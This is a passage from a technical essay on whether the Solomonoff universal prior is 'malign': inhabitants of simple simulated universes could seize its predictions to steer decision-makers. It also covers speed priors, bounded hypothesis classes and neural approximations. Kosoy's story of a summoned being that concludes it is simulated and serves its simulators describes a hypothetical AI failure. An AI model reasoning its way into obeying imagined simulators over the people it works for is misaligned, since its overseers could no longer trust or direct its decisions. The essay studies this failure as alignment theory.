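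Xu (2020) gives a fuller account of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Calling the prior "malign" means that beings with their own aims control a significant share of its predictions.

### From a simple universe to a false prediction

Suppose people use the universal prior to predict the data from a camera, and then make important decisions based on the predictions. The argument goes as follows:

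1. A short program runs a simple universe. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, yet the resulting patterns can carry out any computation. Only the program's length affects its weight, so it can run for as long as life needs to evolve.
2. Intelligent life appears somewhere in this universe and spreads until it controls much of it.
3. The inhabitants discover that their laws of physics are simple. They infer that a short program could be running their universe, which would mean that their behaviour affects the universal prior.
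4. They look for output channels, which are simple ways for a program to read a string of bits out of their universe. One example is to check a particular cell at regular intervals. They take control of the channels they can reach.
5. They simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions.
6. They write the data that one of these predictors has already seen into a channel. The program that reads this channel now fits the predictor's whole history.
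7. When an important decision comes up, they write whatever will lead the people using the predictor to do what the inhabitants want.

Xu also gives an example in which we are the inhabitants. The mixture includes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control that program's output by moving iron. The program is long, so we would gain almost no influence over the prediction, but a civilisation that understood its own physics could look for channels with shorter descriptions.

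The shortest description of a camera's data might describe a different, very simple universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python that deletes every character of code unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The rule doesn't apply to text in quotation marks, and Python's `exec` command runs quoted text as code. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type `exec` with every letter repeated ten times, followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks.

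### Why the threat needs no extra bits

One objection is that a predictor that gives n correct symbols and then turns malign must be more complicated than one that stays correct. This is true of a punishing program.

Xu replies that a program that runs a universe contains only the laws of physics, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, so the change of behaviour doesn't have to be written into it. The inhabitants predict well at first because accurate predictions give them influence, and later they decide to use that influence. The program would be the same length if they had decided to predict honestly forever.

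The argument also applies to an agent like AIXI, but the program must also feed the agent's actions into the inhabitants' universe, because an environment has to respond to those actions. An ordinary model needs something similar, since it has to specify which events in the world the agent's actions control. The inhabitants can then give the agent ordinary rewards for going Left and a reward of 0 for going Right.

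### Count the bits on both sides

Xu roughly estimates how many bits the inhabitants' universe needs. The rules of the Game of Life take about 4 bytes in the most favourable language he found, and an 8-by-8 grid for the starting pattern takes 8 bytes. A rule for reading one cell at long intervals takes perhaps 2 more. He rounds the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Christiano thinks Turing machines with only two to four internal states could probably run universes with life in them.

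A short description of a universe isn't enough, because the program also has to output the right data. Suppose that the honest model, which simulates our universe and reads the camera, takes 500 bits:

- 200 bits for the laws of physics and the starting state;
- 250 bits to locate the camera in space and time;
- 50 bits to read its data out of the hardware.

Suppose the manipulated model needs 130 bits for the inhabitants' universe and 40 bits for the output channel. If only about one in a thousand such civilisations tries to influence the prior, the model's weight falls by that factor, which is equivalent to adding about 10 bits, for a total of about 180.

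The inhabitants also have to choose this camera from their possible targets. Each channel carries only one stream of data, so they have to divide their channels among the targets. If this camera gets a share of $2^{-k}$, the choice adds k bits.

If the inhabitants chose targets in proportion to the weight that honest models give each data stream, k would be 500, and the manipulated model would take 680 bits and be negligible. But they can ignore lifeless planets, cameras whose data nobody predicts, and predictions that don't affect anything they care about. If only a fraction $2^{-X}$ of the honest weight belongs to streams that feed important decisions, considering only those streams increases this camera's share by a factor of $2^X$, so k falls to 500 − X. This saving of X bits is called the anthropic update.

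The 500 bits then cancel when we compare the two models:

$$\frac{\text{weight of the manipulated model}}{\text{weight of the honest model}}=2^{X-180}$$

Both models fit the whole history, so conditioning doesn't change this ratio. The table shows the posterior weight of the manipulated model if these are the only two candidates.

| Saving X | Bits to choose the target | Total for the manipulated model | Its posterior weight |
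|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 680 | about 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| 160 | 340 | 520 | about 1 in a million |
| 180 | 320 | 500 | 50% |
| 200 | 300 | 480 | 99.9999% |

In the last row, limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 no longer protects the agent. A gloomy hypothesis needed a probability of only 1/6 to change the agent's choice in the first left-or-right example, and the manipulated model can exceed that even if it is two bits longer than the honest one. Ignoring small probabilities makes the problem worse, because when X is 200, an agent that ignored every hypothesis with a probability below one in a million would ignore the honest model.

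All of these numbers are made up, and the real value of X is very uncertain. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal machine that suits the inhabitants, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. Together these save about 30 to 40 bits. Xu allots 128 bits to the universe and its channel, so the inhabitants would need to save roughly 90 more by ignoring data that nobody feeds into a universal prior.

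They may well save that much. Xu suggests that the observations showing someone is using the prior for an important decision contain at least a megabyte of raw information. But a megabyte of observations can have a short description. X also can't exceed the length of the honest model, because that model's own weight counts towards the fraction $2^{-X}$. X is therefore at most 500 in this example, but nobody knows how long the honest model of a real camera is.

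Very little of the argument is proved. We can prove that programs like these have positive weight, and that the ratio between two models' weights stays constant while they make the same predictions. Nobody has proved that a 130-bit universe can contain intelligent life, that its inhabitants would be interested in the universal prior, or that X is large enough. The conclusion depends on the kind of constants that theorists usually ignore.

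### Could the inhabitants find the output channel?

Michael Cohen, who also worked on the Mentee agent, doubts that the inhabitants could know which part of their universe affects the machine's output. They live on the machine's work tapes, and nothing there depends on what the machine writes on its output tape. So they can't learn the output rule by observation, however intelligent they are.

He gives the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, all using 0s and 1s. There are 80 combinations of internal state and symbols, and for each one the machine could output a 0, a 1 or nothing. That allows $3^{80}$ output rules. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, guessing the whole rule would be like guessing 127 random bits.

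Cohen adds that the inhabitants would have little reason to try to manipulate the prediction. If someone is running their universe to make predictions, its output must have matched the data so far, and changing that output could end the simulation. He also expects the output to depend on complicated features of their world, since a much simpler program could reproduce anything that happens in a simple part of it. To change the output, the inhabitants might therefore have to disrupt things they care about without knowing what effect this would have.

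Christiano replies that the honest model has the same difficulty. No simple output rule reads the data from a camera. The data might be a pattern of magnetisation on a moving hard drive, and a program needs many extra instructions to find it. But the inhabitants can ignore the output rules they can't influence and prepare for many of the others at once. They could run physics experiments at energies that never occur naturally, arrange matter into patterns the size of stars, or build vast numbers of cameras. Christiano challenges critics to propose a rule for reading a camera that he can't beat with a simpler rule for reading something an advanced civilisation controls.

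The inhabitants evolve late, so a program that starts reading at the beginning of their universe will have produced a lot of output before they can interfere. But the honest model also has to skip billions of years before the camera exists, and a program can specify some very large numbers in a few bits. The program could also start reading when the inhabitants produce a pattern that would never occur naturally.

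#### A search without inhabitants

Cohen has another objection. A program could search through possible universes for important data streams and predict those streams honestly. This gives it the same saving X as the inhabitants, so X cancels, and the comparison is between the bits needed for the search and the bits needed for the inhabitants. In a discussion with Christiano, Cohen gave these estimates:

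| Part | Best guess in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later change a prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the inhabitants** | **96** | |
| **Direct search for important streams** | **30** | 18–100 |

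By his best guesses, the manipulated models are 66 bits longer than the direct search, so they have about 10⁻²⁰ of its weight. But the ranges are wide. If the low estimates for the inhabitants are all right, they add up to 47 bits, while the direct search could take 100 bits. The manipulated models would then have nearly all the weight.

Christiano points out that the 20 bits for the last two decisions mean that only one civilisation in a million attempts this. He finds that surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thinks a program could search for patterns that a civilisation has made as a signal, and that this would take fewer bits than searching for important predictions. Cohen's preliminary guess was that the two searches differ by only 8 to 15 bits, and they didn't reach agreement.

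### Can anyone simulate an uncomputable predictor?

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a problem with the step where the inhabitants look for people who use the universal prior. The prior is uncomputable and the inhabitants live inside a program, so they can't calculate what it would predict or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can find people who use a computable approximation.

A practical approximation would probably favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe, including galaxies that have nothing to do with the camera, is extremely slow, so such an approximation would give it little weight. In that case, the inhabitants can influence the true universal prior but can't work out what to do with this influence, while they can understand the approximations but can't influence them. (Limits on running time raise further questions, which depend on the exact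 form of the limit.)

The inhabitants would also have to simulate the predictor, which runs their own program among many others. Each nested simulation runs slower than the one containing it, so by the time theirs reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment may already be in their own past.

One reply is that people can often influence a process without being able to reproduce it. Suppose a government asks ten experts for advice. One of them can guess how it will decide whom to trust, and present his opinion accordingly, without simulating the government and the other nine experts. Similarly, the inhabitants may need only a rough idea of what the predictor will do.

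Nostalgebraist answers that small errors aren't always harmless. In fluid mechanics, air with no viscosity behaves very differently from air with a tiny amount, because even a little viscosity creates a thin layer of slow air around a wing. Similarly, when a predictor contains programs that try to predict it, assuming that these programs' inhabitants can compute the prior exactly might give the wrong answer, even if their approximation is excellent. Nobody has worked out which of these comparisons is right.

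### How long can the manipulation last?

The earlier bound on mistakes still holds. If the camera's data follow the 500-bit honest model exactly, the predictor makes at most 500 mistakes, however many civilisations interfere. But the inhabitants would concentrate their interference on the few predictions that matter most.

The bound also assumes that some program can generate the data. If people act on the predictions and the camera records what they do, the data depend on a predictor that no program can compute, so the bound may not apply.

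Wyeth (2025) considers the long run in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The inhabitants can choose a moment to interfere without making the program much longer only if that moment has a short description. There are few short descriptions, so these moments become rare, and the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But this can take a very long time, as it can with the punishing programs that wait for a late try.

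In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai argues that even this weakening might not happen. The simulators can stop each simulation soon after they interfere and use the freed computing power to start another that matches the real history up to the present. New simulations that fit all the data then replace the failed ones.

The manipulators' influence might also cancel out if many civilisations want different things, as with programs that punish Right and programs that reward it. Xu replies that weights fall exponentially with program length, so one especially simple universe may dominate any particular decision. Even 100 equally simple universes could avoid a conflict if each tried to influence a given decision only 1% of the time. Each would then get about a hundredth of the available influence, which may be worth having if the stakes are large enough.

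### Is it a mistake to believe in the manipulators?

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) claims that the argument is a kind of simulation argument and doesn't really depend on Solomonoff's prior. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of people who are about to make important decisions, then anyone about to make such a decision has reason to suspect that they are in a simulation.

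Wei Dai's comment gives a version with numbers. Suppose a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of a real planet, and the civilisation and the planet have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. A program that describes the real planet must specify the laws, the planet's starting conditions and its location, while one that describes a simulation must specify the same laws, the civilisation's starting conditions and the simulation's location. If these descriptions are about equally long, the simulations together have a trillion times the weight of the real planet.

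If this reasoning is sound, the weight that the universal prior gives to the simulators may be correct. Wyeth used to think so, because he regarded the prior as a correct way to weigh evidence. He partly changed his mind after talking to several researchers at a conference, particularly Sam Eisenstat.

It changed because Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer in the universe. Under the prior, its data might just as easily come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest model therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to something that thinks. People take this for granted because they know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. The manipulators' universe needs almost no extra bits to specify this, because its inhabitants only care about influencing decision-makers. Wyeth thinks this could give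 the manipulated model an unfair advantage.

Wyeth still has many reservations about the argument. The inhabitants' universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve early enough that specifying the time doesn't take too many bits. The inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, which Wyeth suspects would be a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators. The people using the predictor must live in a universe simple enough to simulate. He compares the argument to "I think, therefore God exists", and guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

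A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could protect itself by refusing to give in, because the simulators would gain nothing by simulating an agent that would never do what they want. Another commenter replies that the agent wouldn't recognise the manipulation as a threat it could refuse. Its model of the world would predict that most of its available actions would turn out terribly, and it needs that model to make any decision.

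### Does it matter outside the theory?

abramdemski, in *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists a post by Charlie Steiner with the title "The solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." There is an obvious reason to agree with him, which Xu acknowledges: the prior is so hard to compute that its faults might never affect a real decision.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, disagrees. In a review of Xu's post, she argues that the problem doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff's method. It can affect any agent that has three features:

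- it prefers simple explanations;
- its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations;
- it can reason well enough to estimate what kinds of civilisation exist in simple universes and what they would want.

Kosoy calls an agent with the second feature "cartesian", because it treats its own experience as separate from the physical world. To connect the two, each hypothesis needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the universe the agent's observations come from. In the earlier example, the bridge rule is the 300 bits for finding and reading the camera. Kosoy thinks manipulated hypotheses win because they need fewer bits for the bridge rule.

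She illustrates the problem with a story in which seven wizards summon a being to save their world. The being quickly works out the laws of physics, which are simple and give no sign of a simulation. But it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It then realises that many civilisations would want to simulate a world like this one, and would focus on its most influential person. It concludes that it is in a simulation and starts serving the simulators.

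If Kosoy is right, an AI could have this problem just by thinking about simulations in the abstract and taking its conclusions seriously, even if it doesn't run the universal prior. Her argument is informal, though, and she leaves a formal analysis for future work.

### Change the prior or change the agent

Xu suggests choosing the universal machine at random, perhaps using very detailed historical data. The inhabitants would have to simulate that history precisely to learn which machine to target. If they couldn't, they would lose the part of X that comes from focusing on predictors whose machines suit them, which is 20 to 30 bits on Xu's numbers. This wouldn't stop inhabitants who had enough computing power to simulate the history, or who cooperated with civilisations that the other machines favour.

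Another proposal, from the comments on Xu's post, is for an AI to stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy replies that an AI that stops for every tiny conflict will never do anything. But if it ignores hypotheses below some probability, it may ignore the honest one, because the manipulated hypotheses could be astronomically more probable.

Kosoy would instead remove the separation between the agent and the world. Her proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, combines two ideas.

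The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds that are too complicated for the agent to model exactly. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over sequences of observations, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of such distributions. The agent judges each option by the distribution in the set under which that option does worst.

AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) describes an agent that can predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence but knows nothing about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian might treat each odd bit as a fair coin toss. If a third of them are 1s, the fair-coin hypothesis assigns probability zero to what happens in the long run, so the theorem on merging of opinions doesn't apply to it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can make a definite prediction about the even bits and allow many possible patterns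 for the odd ones, so it can be useful even if the agent never finds an exact model of the whole sequence.

The "physicalist" part changes what a hypothesis describes. Instead of a stream of observations, it describes a universe and the computations that take place there. The agent is one of these computations, and it looks for itself wherever the universe runs its program. An honest hypothesis then doesn't need 300 bits to locate a camera and read its data. Most of the inhabitants' saving came from skipping the places without an important sensor, so they lose much of their advantage. (A universe that is simpler than ours and contains a simulation of the agent might still be a serious competitor.)

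One drawback of the theory's original form is that the agent can never prefer that a computation not take place, so it can't treat a life of suffering as worse than no life. Kosoy suspects that two physicalist agents with the same goals would eventually reach the same beliefs, which would make it harder for manipulators to mislead one of them, but she hasn't proved this.

She also thinks a cartesian agent might learn to reason as a physicalist without anyone designing it to. One of its hypotheses could itself be a physicalist agent that tries to predict accurately so that it gains weight. That might protect the cartesian agent from simulators in other universes, but the cartesian agent would then be relying on another agent with its own goals.

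## Check what remains when computation is limited

No computer can calculate the universal prior, so any real agent will have to use something weaker. Its designer can make slow programs less probable, exclude programs above a certain size, use a much smaller class of hypotheses, or train a neural network to imitate the prior. Some of these changes weaken the threats considerably, but others barely affect them.

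### Charge programs for their running time

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior in 2002 that penalises slow programs as well as long ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it and introduced a simpler variant:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over the programs that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. In Schmidhuber's version, the numerator is $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ up to a constant factor, so each bit of length counts twice. Under the variant, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

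Both priors still predict well when the data are easy to compute. Suppose a 10,000-bit program prints the true sequence and takes n² steps to print n symbols. The variant gives the first n symbols a probability of at least $2^{-10{,}000}/n^2$. By the same argument as for the universal prior, the predictor can make at most about 10,060 mistakes over a billion symbols. The universal prior's limit would be 10,000, and the difference grows with the logarithm of n. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for sequences that involve chance, but only for their own variant.

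An algorithm can approximate these priors as closely as one likes, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior, and doubly exponentially for the variant. No algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time. If one could, a fast program could use it to calculate each prediction and output the opposite symbol. The predictor would then be wrong every time on a sequence that it should learn with only logarithmically many mistakes.

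The punishing program is barely slower than the ordinary model p, because the wrapper only reads an action and checks a condition in each cycle. If this makes the program 1% slower, it loses as much weight as it would from 0.014 extra bits. With 40 extra bits, the program's weight relative to p is still almost exactly $2^{-40}$ under the variant. Under Schmidhuber's prior it is about $2^{-80}$, which is enough to neutralise a penalty of $2^{64}$. But a penalty of $2^{128}$ takes no more bits to specify and gives an expected loss of $2^{48}$.

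#### When the victims have to be simulated

A charge for running time can do more against Pascal's mugging, if a death counts only when the program has actually simulated the victim. Suppose p took $t_0$ steps to reproduce the history, and the punishing program took about as long and has a posterior weight of w. It then simulates N victims, which takes at least N steps, before it prints a report of their deaths. The prior charges for every step up to the end of the report, so the expected number of deaths is at most

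$$w\cdot\frac{t_0}{t_0+N}\cdot N\;<\;w\,t_0$$

If w is $2^{-40}$ and $t_0$ is a billion, this is less than 0.001 even when N is 3↑↑↑↑3, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

The limit grows with $t_0$, which increases as the history gets longer. If simulating each victim takes $s$ steps, the limit is $wt_0/s$, or $w$ times the number of people that $p$ could have simulated in the time it has already used. The expected loss is below 0.1 lives for a model that could have simulated a hundred billion people, but the threat can outweigh one life if the model could have simulated more than $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion.

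It also matters when the program reports the deaths. If it reports each one immediately, the charge for the first death doesn't include the time needed to simulate the later ones. Suppose each simulation takes one step, and any weight that the program loses by running longer counts as no further deaths. The expected number of deaths is then about

$$w\,t_0\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N}{t_0}\right)$$

This grows very slowly, but 3↑↑4 is large enough to make the expected loss about 7.6 billion deaths when $t_0$ is a billion. Dividing by the square of the running time would keep the total below $wt_0$ again.

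#### When a written number is enough

The charge hardly helps if the utility function reads a number that the program prints. A program can print T digits in about T steps, and T digits can name a penalty of around $10^T$. The expected loss is then roughly

$$w\cdot\frac{t_0}{t_0+T}\cdot10^T$$

With the same values of w and $t_0$, a 100-digit penalty gives an expected loss of about $10^{88}$. Increasing T to a billion only halves the program's probability, but the penalty then has a billion digits. If the utility function accepts up-arrow notation, the program can write 3↑↑↑↑3 in six symbols. So the speed prior works against the mugging only if large losses require a lot of computation.

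De Blanc's 2007 divergence theorem doesn't apply to a speed prior. The theorem assumes a computable lower bound on probabilities. With a speed prior, such a bound would require an upper limit on every program's running time, and no algorithm can find one, since some programs never finish.

But the expected-utility sum can still diverge for other reasons. Consider the programs that print a penalty of T nines, for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Specifying T reduces a program's weight by a factor of roughly $T(\log_2 T)^2$, and printing the digits reduces it by a factor of at most about T more. The penalty grows like $10^T$, so the terms of the sum grow without limit. By contrast, if the only losses are simulated deaths that the program reports at the end, each program adds at most $wt_0$. Since $w$ is already divided by the time the program used on the history, multiplying by $t_0$ leaves a term proportional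 to $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and the total is finite by Kraft's inequality.

### Exclude long and slow programs

A smaller hypothesis space is another way out that de Blanc lists in his 2009 paper. The most direct method is to allow only programs of at most L bits and stop each of them after s steps. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define a computable version of Solomonoff's prior like this, with an extra limit of n symbols on the output:

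$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U^s(p)$ is what the universal machine has printed after s steps, and strings longer than n have probability zero. As all three limits grow, the formula approaches the full universal prior.

If the true program has ℓ bits and is within the limits, the usual bound on mistakes still holds, so the predictor makes at most ℓ mistakes before it reaches the limit on time or output.

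Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove a more general bound that also covers environments outside the class. For any Bayesian mixture, the total expected squared error is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\left\{\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho}+D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\right\}$$

where ρ ranges over the models in the mixture, $w_\rho$ is the prior weight of ρ, and $D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ measures how badly ρ predicts data from the true environment μ. The mixture therefore predicts well if it contains at least one good model with a reasonable weight. Like on-policy convergence, though, the bound covers only the results of the actions that the agent actually takes.

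Limits on length and running time that allow p usually allow the punishing program too. Suppose p is 10,000 bits long and takes a billion steps to reproduce the history, while the punishing program is 10,040 bits long and takes 1.01 billion steps. A designer who allows 20,000 bits and 2 billion steps includes both, and the punishing program still has $2^{-40}$ times the weight of p. To exclude the punishing program by length but keep p, the designer would have to set the limit less than 40 bits above the length of p, which they don't know. That limit would also exclude any ordinary model at least 40 bits longer than p.

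Cutting off the running time does at least make every expected-utility sum finite, because there are only finitely many programs and none can print more than s digits. But if s is 2 billion, a penalty can have up to 2 billion digits, so one improbable program can still decide the agent's choice. (A time limit may exclude the universes with manipulators in them, but it may also exclude the honest model that simulates ours.)

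### Use a small class of hypotheses

Veness and colleagues built what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI, using models called prediction suffix trees instead of trying to run all short programs. Each tree uses the last few bits of the history, up to a fixed depth D, to assign a probability to the next bit. The history includes the agent's actions, so a tree can make different predictions for Left and Right. The prior gives smaller trees more weight.

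The number of these trees grows doubly exponentially with D, but an algorithm called context-tree weighting calculates the exact average over all of them in time proportional to D for each bit. The agent then plans by sampling possible futures from this mixture instead of searching exhaustively as AIXI does.

#### What the trees predict for an untried action

Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a context, such as "the last action was Right". If the tree has seen a zeros and b ones in that context, it gives the next bit this probability of being a one:

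$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

In a context that has never come up, the probability is 1/2.

For example, consider trees of depth 1 whose only context is the latest action, with a one-bit reward. There are two possible trees, each with prior weight 1/2. One ignores the action and the other separates Left from Right. Suppose the agent has gone Left n times and always received 0. The table shows the probability that its first Right will give a reward of 1.

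| Left steps so far | Tree that ignores the action | Tree that separates the actions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 50% | 27.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 50% | 25.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 50% | 25.00% |

The two trees make identical predictions for Left, so their weights stay equal forever, just as the weights of p and the punishing program stay in the same ratio. The mixture's estimate for Right is therefore the average of what happened on Left and an uninformed guess. If Left had always given 1 instead, the agent would expect about 0.75 from Right and have no reason to try it.

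A small class doesn't necessarily give disasters a small probability. Suppose the agent stores its reward in eight bits, and the trees separate Left from Right for every bit. In a context that has never come up, the trees treat all 256 possible rewards as equally likely. The worst reward then has a probability of 1/256, which is far more than $2^{-40}$. Rewards are bounded in this setting, but if the designer includes a catastrophic value among the 256, it gets that same probability for every untried action.

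#### Why the trees can't state a dated threat

A tree of fixed depth D uses only the last D bits of history and doesn't track the step number. It can represent "going Right leads to a bad reward" or "going Right after three Lefts leads to a bad reward", but not "going Right on step 1,000,000 leads to a bad reward". It also generally can't represent a threat to punish the hundredth Right, because the previous 99 may not all fall within those D bits.

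Every threat in this class therefore applies each time the same context returns, which makes it much easier to refute than a threat from a program that waits for a later try. If the agent has gone Right 1,000 times in some context and received a reward bit of 1 every time, the leaf for that context gives the next reward bit a 1 in 2,002 chance of being 0.

However, the agent can no longer predict events tied to a specific step, even when they are real. If the right-hand machine will explode on step 1,000,000, no tree can represent that, although a short program could. The convergence guarantee covers environments in which the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, always in the same way.

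### Train a network on random programs

A neural network can learn from a much wider class of programs without listing them. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct symbol. The predictor with the lowest average penalty across the random programs is the Bayesian mixture over those programs. A network that reached this minimum would therefore reproduce a limited version of Solomonoff's prior.

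The programs were written in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. Each could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print at most 256 symbols. The networks trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million in total. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried several designs, including Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

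They tested the method on three kinds of data:

- **Random context trees.** Context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions here. After training on this kind of data, the largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close.
- **Fifteen algorithmic tasks**, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Larger networks did better, and the largest Transformer did best.
- **Random programs.** All the networks beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs that had generated the data, which the networks couldn't see. Their errors were larger when the program was longer.

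Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better on the algorithmic tasks. But the Transformers' predictions failed on sequences four times longer than those in training, while the LSTMs did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's method.

Even if p had generated every training sequence, and its 40-bit punishing version had appeared at the corresponding rate, 64 million samples would contain only about 0.00006 copies of it on average. The training data for a network like this will almost certainly never include the punishing program. The probability the network assigns to the threat will therefore depend on how it generalises from other programs, and we can infer little about that from the prior's weight of $2^{-40}$.

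#### A good average can hide bad predictions

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study what happens when training is imperfect. This recent preprint credits AI tools with developing and drafting the proofs, which Li and Teng checked and revised. Let η be the amount, in bits, by which a network's average loss over a whole sequence exceeds the lowest possible loss. If we average the network's extra squared error over all environments according to their prior weights, it is at most about 0.69η. But in an individual environment of weight w, the total error can be as large as a constant times

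$$\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

The first term is the usual loss incurred while learning, and the second is the loss from imperfect training. The second can be very large in a rare environment.

Their proof uses an opening sequence that has a small probability q under the mixture but always occurs in one particular environment. After this opening, the network replaces its next m predictions with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most q bits to the average loss, so the network can replace η/q predictions. With η at a millionth of a bit and q at $2^{-40}$, that is about 1.1 million predictions.

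The same reasoning applies to false threats. If p is 10,000 bits long, the agent's whole history may have a probability of only about $2^{-10{,}000}$ under the mixture. If a network wrongly predicted disaster with 99% confidence after this history, its average loss would rise by only about 6.6 × $2^{-10{,}000}$ bits. An ideal predictor has to give the punishing program a tiny weight, but a trained network with an excellent average score might treat the threat as nearly certain, or ignore a real one.

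A designer can reduce this risk by training on more examples of the cases that matter. Li and Teng show that if a fraction λ of the training data comes from some family of environments, imperfect training adds an error, averaged over that family, of at most the order of $\log_2(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$. Giving the family 1% of the data therefore limits the second term to about 100η, however rare the family was before. To reduce the risk for Right, the designer would need data on what happens when the agent goes Right, which an agent that always goes Left doesn't collect.

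The choice of universal machine also matters. If changing machines alters description lengths by at most $c$ bits, the bound on the average error multiplies η by up to $4^c$, which is 16,384 for seven bits.

#### Watching and acting

According to Li and Teng, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of training as learning to compress data and names imperfect training as an important open problem. Other researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff's method at all. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they do not. The 2026 paper's experiment uses 11,250 simple rules that generate binary sequences and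 compares a direct search over short programs with context-tree weighting and a small Transformer.

The experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues and the theorems by Li and Teng concern predictors that observe but don't act. Good results in that setting don't show what a network would predict about an action nobody has taken. To test this, one could train a network on histories that include actions, leave Right out of some of them, and then check its predictions after a first Right. In a small class such as the context trees, one could compare those predictions with the exact mixture's.

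### Computable priors may never agree

Limiting computation also weakens a standard defence of Solomonoff's method. Critics object that the prior depends on the universal machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders can reply to the first objection that predictors using different machines will eventually agree if they observe the same sequence, and to the second that we can use a computable approximation. In 2022, the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out that these replies conflict.

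The conflict comes from an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor whose probabilities for the next bit always add up to 1, a program can construct a sequence by calculating those probabilities at each step and choosing a bit to which the predictor gives no more than 1/2. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor gives its first n bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

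Every computable approximation therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. When they do, the theorem on merging of opinions doesn't guarantee that they will come to agree. If one gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it also gives positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

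Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss and another is certain that every bit will be 0. After a million zeros, the first still assigns probability 0 to an endless run of zeros, while the second assigns it probability 1. Neither is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's prior, but more careful approximations can also differ in which sequences they rule out.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) similarly uses Putnam's argument to argue that two computability requirements for a universal predictor fundamentally conflict. A designer could avoid disagreement among approximations by accepting only those that rule out exactly the same sequences. But they would all have to rule out some computable sequences, so the designer would be assuming, before seeing any data, that those sequences never occur.

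Two agents with different computable approximations may disagree forever about disasters that don't depend on their actions, even if they watch the same events. The choice of approximation may therefore matter to an agent facing threats, even for these disasters.
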